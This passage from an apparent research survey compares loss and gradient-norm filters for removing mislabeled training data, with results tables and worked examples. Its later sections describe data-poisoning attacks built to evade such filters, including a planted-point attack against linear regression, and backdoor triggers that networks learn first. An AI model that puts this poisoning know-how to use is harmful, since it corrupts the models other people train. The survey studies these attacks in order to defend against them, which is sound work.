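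*Late Stopping* (2023) tries to keep difficult examples by training for longer. It counts the passes through the data before the network first predicts an example's given label several times in a row. Mislabeled examples usually take the longest, so a difficult but correctly labeled example can be kept if the network learns it sooner than those.

### Comparisons of detectors

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish three reasons an example may be hard to learn: its label is wrong, its input comes from outside the intended data, or it is valid but rare. A dataset's owner would correct or remove the first two kinds, but should keep the rare examples and perhaps collect more like them. They also reviewed the original evaluations of 18 scores and found that those for small-loss selection, GraNd and EL2N showed examples that the scores flagged, or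 the accuracy of models trained on selected data, but did not measure how well the scores find any of the three kinds.

Myrtakis (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, tested several influence-based scores on images and tabular data. Self-influence detected mislabeled examples well, but none of the scores could detect anomalous inputs. This partly helps a label filter, because an unusual input with a correct label does not automatically get a high score. Myrtakis also criticises existing scores for ignoring how an example's influence changes during training, which is the main weakness in Li and colleagues' results.

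A gradient's direction may be more informative than its length, although the evidence doesn't settle how best to use it. George and colleagues tested ten detectors, including small loss, TracIn and self-influence, on 19 text and tabular datasets. AGRA, which checks whether an example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient of other examples, was the most consistent. But its lead was small, and the detectors' results overlapped so much that George and colleagues declared no clear winner. Their models were linear classifiers and boosted decision trees, so the comparison is weak evidence about memorisation in deep networks.

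Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, trained a vision transformer on six image datasets with 40% to 60% of the labels corrupted. At 40% corruption, selecting examples by gradient magnitude gave a mean test accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training. Their own method, which gives more weight to examples whose gradients would move the network towards a reference model, reached 75.8%. But the reference model had been trained on clean data, which is unavailable to someone who has only corrupted labels. AGRA does not need a reference model, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than ordinary training at every corruption rate.

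The type of corruption may explain part of the disagreement between such studies. George and colleagues tested each detector twice on the same datasets, once with 30% of the labels redrawn at random and once with labels from imperfect automatic rules, such as keyword matches. Filtering worked less well on the rule-based errors, and a detector's performance on random errors did not predict its performance on rule-based ones.

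## Training results under random, structured and adversarial corruption

Liu and colleagues trained the same network with a loss filter and with PRL(L), which ranks examples by loss-layer gradient norm, so their results isolate the effect of the ranking score on test accuracy. They used a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ran every setting three times and averaged the accuracy over the last ten passes through the data. They also tested Co-teaching, in which two networks use the loss to pick training examples for each other, and Co-PRL(L), which uses the loss-layer gradient norm instead. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

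| Corruption | No filter | Loss, one network | PRL(L), one network | Co-teaching | Co-PRL(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 30% | 63.2 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 44.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 70% | 24.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 25% | 68.3 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 35% | 58.7 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
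| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 45% | 48.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 30% | 32.8 | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 20.5 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 70% | 9.9 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 25% | 40.4 | 40.5 | 47.6 | 43.0 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 35% | 34.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 27.7 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

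The loss-layer norm beats the loss in every row, with one network and with two, but the gap depends on the corruption. With one network on CIFAR-10, the gap is about 2 points under symmetric corruption. Under pair-flip corruption, it grows from 4.8 points at a 25% rate to 12.5 points at 45%. Adding a second network removes most of this gap. At 45% pair-flip corruption, the loss filter improves from 59.0% to 72.4% with a second network, and switching to the loss-layer norm then adds only 1.4 points.

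On CIFAR-100, the single-network loss filter makes almost no difference under pair-flip corruption, with accuracy within 0.2 points of ordinary training at all three corruption rates. Co-teaching, which adds a second network, gains only 2 to 3 points. It is still less accurate than PRL(L), which uses only one network, and trails Co-PRL(L) by 5 to 7 points.

All these networks used batch normalization. When Liu and colleagues removed it from both two-network methods, Co-teaching lost its robustness while Co-PRL(L) remained robust.

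### Why pair-flip corruption favours the loss-layer norm

The theoretical guarantee for PRL(L) applies almost equally well to filtering by loss, so it can't explain gaps of this size. They more likely arise because the loss-layer gradient norm, unlike the loss, also depends on whether the network favours one particular class other than the label.

Suppose a network has learned to recognise cats but has not yet memorised individual labels. Under 45% pair-flip corruption, its best prediction for every cat is 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". Suppose the network also sees a correctly labelled bird that it has not learned yet, and gives "bird" a probability of 0.30, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes.

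| Example | Loss | Loss-layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labeled "cat" | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Cat labeled "dog" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bird labeled "bird" | 1.20 | 0.74 |

The loss filter drops the bird first, and PRL(L) drops the mislabeled cat first. Under 50% symmetric corruption, the same network would give a cat a probability of 0.50 for "cat" and about 0.06 for each other class. A mislabeled cat would have a loss of 2.89 and a gradient norm of 1.08, and both filters would drop it before the bird. This fits the small gaps in the symmetric rows.

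The opposite happened in an earlier example, where PRL(L) dropped a correctly labeled truck because the network classified it as probably an automobile. Under heavy pair-flip corruption, mislabeled examples that fit this pattern are likely to far outnumber ambiguous photographs, so the loss-layer norm is the better choice.

The effect may be stronger on CIFAR-100 because a network with 100 classes to distinguish spreads its probability over many classes for more of the correctly labeled examples. At 35% pair-flip corruption, a mislabeled example of a class the network has learned has a loss of 1.05 and a norm of 0.92. A correctly labeled example with a probability of only 10% for its label, and the rest spread over 99 classes, has a loss of 2.30 but a norm of 0.90, so PRL(L) would still keep it over the mislabeled one. A second network can't help a loss filter much if its predictions are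 also spread out on the same examples. Liu and colleagues make the general argument about concentrated probabilities, but their accuracy tables don't show which examples each filter dropped, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### How many examples to drop

The filters in the table above dropped a share of the data equal to the true corruption rate, which is seldom known in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran Co-PRL(L) with that share set 5 or 10 percentage points too low or too high.

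| Corruption | 10 too low | 5 too low | Exact | 5 too high | 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 45% | 65.1 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 69.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 70% | 53.9 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 32.6 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.7 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
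| CIFAR-100, symmetric 70% | 24.4 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Dropping more examples than were corrupted worked better than dropping the same number in all but one case. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip corruption, dropping 55% of examples instead of 45% gained 5.6 points. This was four times the gain from replacing the loss with the loss-layer norm in the same two-network scheme. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 70% symmetric corruption, where dropping 80% discards at least a third of the correct labels.

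Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of dropping extra examples to variation between batches. When 45% of labels are wrong, a batch of 128 contains on average 58 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of about 6. A filter that drops exactly 45% therefore drops too few in about half of all batches. Dropping 50% reduces this to about one batch in nine, and dropping 55% to about one in a hundred. Imperfect ranking probably also contributes. If some wrong labels have middling scores, a filter can catch them only by dropping some correct examples too.

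A loss filter can need an even larger margin. Shah and colleagues tested a batched version of their min-k method, which computes the losses of 16 examples and trains on the fixed share with the smallest losses. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with directed noise, their term for pair-flip corruption. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and the last column is for training on the correct labels only.

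| Labels wrong | No filter | Drop 10% | Drop 20% | Drop 30% | Drop 40% | Drop 50% | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| 20% | 72.3 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 64.0 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 69.6 | 84.7 |
| 40% | 52.4 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 84.4 |

In their main comparison, Shah and colleagues use a filter that drops 40% of examples, which raises accuracy from 72.3% to 77.8% when 20% of the labels are wrong. Dropping only 20% would have lowered it to 70.2%. Matching the drop share to the corruption rate was worse than no filter at 10%, 20% and 30% corruption, and gained about one point at 40%. The small batches are one likely cause. With 20% of labels wrong, about 40% of batches of 16 contain more than three wrong labels, so a filter that drops three lets some through even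 if it ranks perfectly. Small batches don't explain why filtering did worse than no filter, though. That probably happened because the filter discarded mainly difficult correct examples, which raised the share of wrong labels among the rest.

The same filter worked much better on handwritten digits. With 5,000 training images and 40% directed noise, dropping half of each batch raised accuracy from 72.0% to 94.2%. With 40% random errors, accuracy rose only from 71.8% to 80.9%. This is odd because random errors are usually easier to handle. The captions of both digit tables describe the errors as random, so the two sets of results may be mixed up.

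A filter can also drop far too much data. Liu and colleagues used the original form of the min-k method as a baseline, training only on the example with the smallest loss in each batch. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 9% and 13%, about the same as random guessing. With 128 draws per step, 72% of the steps use an example from the easiest 1% of the data. Shah and colleagues never dropped more than half of a batch in their network experiments, so this result is weak evidence about their method.

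### Regression with corrupted targets

Regression allows a comparison between the loss and the full gradient norm. Liu and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, and predicted the coordinates of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. They first trained a convolutional network on clean coordinates and used it to extract 512 features from each of 19,962 other photographs. They then trained a small three-layer network on the features of 80% of these photographs, with some of the targets corrupted, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

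The results table has columns for PRL(G), PRL(L) and Co-PRL(L) but none labelled as a loss filter. With the squared loss, PRL(L) drops the same examples as a loss filter, and Co-PRL(L) is the same as Co-teaching, so the table compares filtering by loss with filtering by full gradient norm. These are the R² values at 40% corruption, where 1 is perfect. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors without dropping any examples, is included for comparison.

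| Corruption of the targets | No filter | Huber loss | Loss filter, PRL(L) | Full gradient norm, PRL(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False linear rule | −32.22 | −2.53 | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| Signs reversed | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Uniform random values | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.878 | 0.876 |
| Coordinates swapped | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
| Mixture | −3.13 | 0.76 | 0.875 | 0.872 |

Filtering by loss and filtering by the full gradient norm both work very well. Their results differ by at most 0.01 across all 20 combinations of corruption type and rate, while the standard deviations are 0.01 to 0.02. The full gradient norm does slightly better against the false linear rule at rates of 20% and above, and the loss does slightly better against random values and the mixture.

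Liu and colleagues were surprised that PRL(G) did so well, since their theory predicts that the large number of parameters hurts it. They suggest that the shallow network and its initialisation are partly responsible, or that gradients are small in this task. The near-tie is less surprising given that loss and gradient norm rank examples differently only when sensitivity varies, and features from one well-trained network may well have similar lengths for most faces. Also, nobody corrupted the targets of unusually influential photographs, where PRL(G) should have the advantage.

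The task is also easier than ordinary training because corrupted targets could not distort the features, which came from a network trained on clean coordinates. This is close to the setting in which the proofs for linear models apply.

### PRL(G) against PRL(L) on a deep network

To test the two gradient norms directly, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric corruption. They used group normalization because PRL(G) does not work with batch normalization. They ran both filters with and without mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

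PRL(L) was clearly more accurate than PRL(G) in both versions. Mixup improved PRL(L) further but did not help PRL(G). The results are plotted as curves over three runs, without numerical values.

Liu and colleagues' theory does not predict this result, because its limit on the gradient error is at least as tight for PRL(G) as for PRL(L). They nevertheless take the result as confirmation. A simpler explanation is that under random corruption, sensitivity only adds noise to PRL(G)'s ranking. PRL(G) may also have dropped influential, correctly labeled examples that the network needed. In another study, wrong labels stood out less by full gradient norm in networks without batch normalization, so the change of normalization could also have hurt PRL(G).

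Results from one corruption type at one rate are weak evidence about the full gradient norm in general. Symmetric corruption is also the case where the full gradient norm can help least. A test with wrong labels on the most influential images would be more informative.

### Attacks that evade a score

None of the experiments so far used wrong labels chosen to get past a filter. Random labels, swapped classes and false linear rules may be damaging, but they don't depend on the filter's scores.

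Diakonikolas and colleagues designed attacks against filters when they tested SEVER. Their baselines include filters based on the loss, on the full gradient norm, and on how far an example's input or gradient is from the average. The attacker chooses the planted examples' inputs as well as their labels, so these tests are harsher than ones that corrupt only labels.

Their attack on linear regression makes the fitted model predict zero for every input. If the clean data are $(x_i, y_i)$, the attacker adds $n_b$ copies of one point,

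$$x_b=\frac{1}{\beta\,n_b}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad y_b=-\beta .$$

The sum of target times input over the whole dataset is then zero, so least squares gives zero weights. In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the size of $x_b$ and $y_b$ separately and added a little random noise to each copy.

The gradient norm misses these points because the planted gradients can be shorter than the average clean gradient. One of the paper's datasets has 5,000 clean examples with 500 independent Gaussian inputs each. If the true weights have length 1, the clean gradients at zero weights add up to a vector of length about 5,200. The planted gradients must cancel this vector. Since they all point the same way, 500 of them need a length of only about 10 each, compared with about 18 for an average clean gradient. The attacker can also set $\beta$ to an ordinary target value, which gives the planted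 points an ordinary loss.

With only 50 planted points, each of their gradients would need a length of about 105, longer than nearly any clean gradient. This fits the finding that the attack needed roughly 2% of the examples in this dataset to be planted.

When more than about 1.5% of the synthetic data was planted, SEVER did much better than the other filters. Most of the others did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly clean points, which gave the planted points more weight. On a dataset for predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 10% planted examples, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 for training on clean data.

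An attacker who can change only the targets has a harder time combining a large effect with ordinary scores. SEVER's attacker can do both because it also chooses the inputs. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, every target equals its input, and the attacker reverses the sign of the targets for the 10% of examples with the largest inputs in absolute value. Without filtering, this lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 0.12. But every corrupted example then has a residual of at least 1.85, while every clean one has a residual of at most 1.44. A loss filter that drops 10% therefore removes exactly the corrupted examples, and so does PRL(G).

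For classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues used support vector machines, linear classifiers with the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The hinge loss is poorly suited to gradient filtering because its gradient is $-yx$ for every example with a positive loss and zero for the others. The full gradient norm therefore ranks the examples with a positive loss by their input norm $\|x\|$, regardless of how badly the model fits them.

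On synthetic data, the most effective attack against the loss filter raised the filter's test error above 30% with 1.5% planted examples. SEVER's error under the same attack stayed close to the 5.8% obtained by training on clean data. Its worst-case error across attacks was 9.05%. The other baselines performed much like the loss filter.

The results for a spam filter trained on Enron emails were more mixed. None of the 96 attacks defeated all the baselines, so a baseline that fails against one attack may do well against another. With 1% of the training emails planted, the worst-case error was 7.3% for SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% for the baselines, compared with 3% on clean data. With 3% planted, SEVER's worst-case error rose to 13.5%. SEVER did badly against six of 48 attacks, and a third round of filtering reduced the error in all six to 7.4% or less.

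### Wrong labels that the network learns first

Corrupted examples can also have small losses even when the attacker hasn't planned for a loss filter. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, which usually all have the same label. A network trained on them behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts that label whenever the trigger appears. The trigger is a much simpler cue than the shape of a cat, so a network can learn it very quickly.

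In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) applied nine known backdoor attacks to 10% of CIFAR-10 and tracked the average loss on clean and corrupted examples. For all nine, the loss fell faster on the corrupted examples than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and for six it was almost zero on the corrupted examples after two passes. The loss on corrupted examples fell faster for stronger attacks.

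This reverses small-loss selection's assumption that clean examples have the smallest losses. If 10% of the data are corrupted and have the smallest losses, a filter that drops the 10% with the largest losses removes only clean examples and raises the corrupted share to 11.1%. The same could happen by accident if every photograph from one source had the same watermark and wrong label. The mislabeled airplane over open sea, from the first section, is a milder case.

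Dropping the examples with the smallest losses instead does not solve the problem. Li, Koren and colleagues note that their curves are averages, so some corrupted examples still have high losses, and that certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. If training lasts more than about 20 passes, many clean examples have small losses too. Their method uses small losses only to identify some of the suspects. Early in training, it keeps pushing losses back up to a threshold, which makes the fast-learned examples easier to pick out, and isolates the 1% of the data with the lowest losses. Later it raises the loss on these examples so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. So few examples are enough because they all share one trigger and one label, which is rarely true of ordinary labeling errors.

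Neither gradient filter is likely to do better than a loss filter here, because both gradient norms normally shrink with the loss once the network has fitted a wrong label. Corrupted examples may have large gradients before then, but only for the first one or two passes through the data, when PRL(L) and Co-teaching have dropped almost no examples.

Direct measurements of these gradients are less clear. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes earlier work that found a difference in gradient norms when poisoned examples were present and proposed clipping each gradient and adding noise as a defence. *HaS-Nets* (2020) compared the gradient norms of poisoned and clean examples during training with this defence and found that they were close in one variant of its attack.
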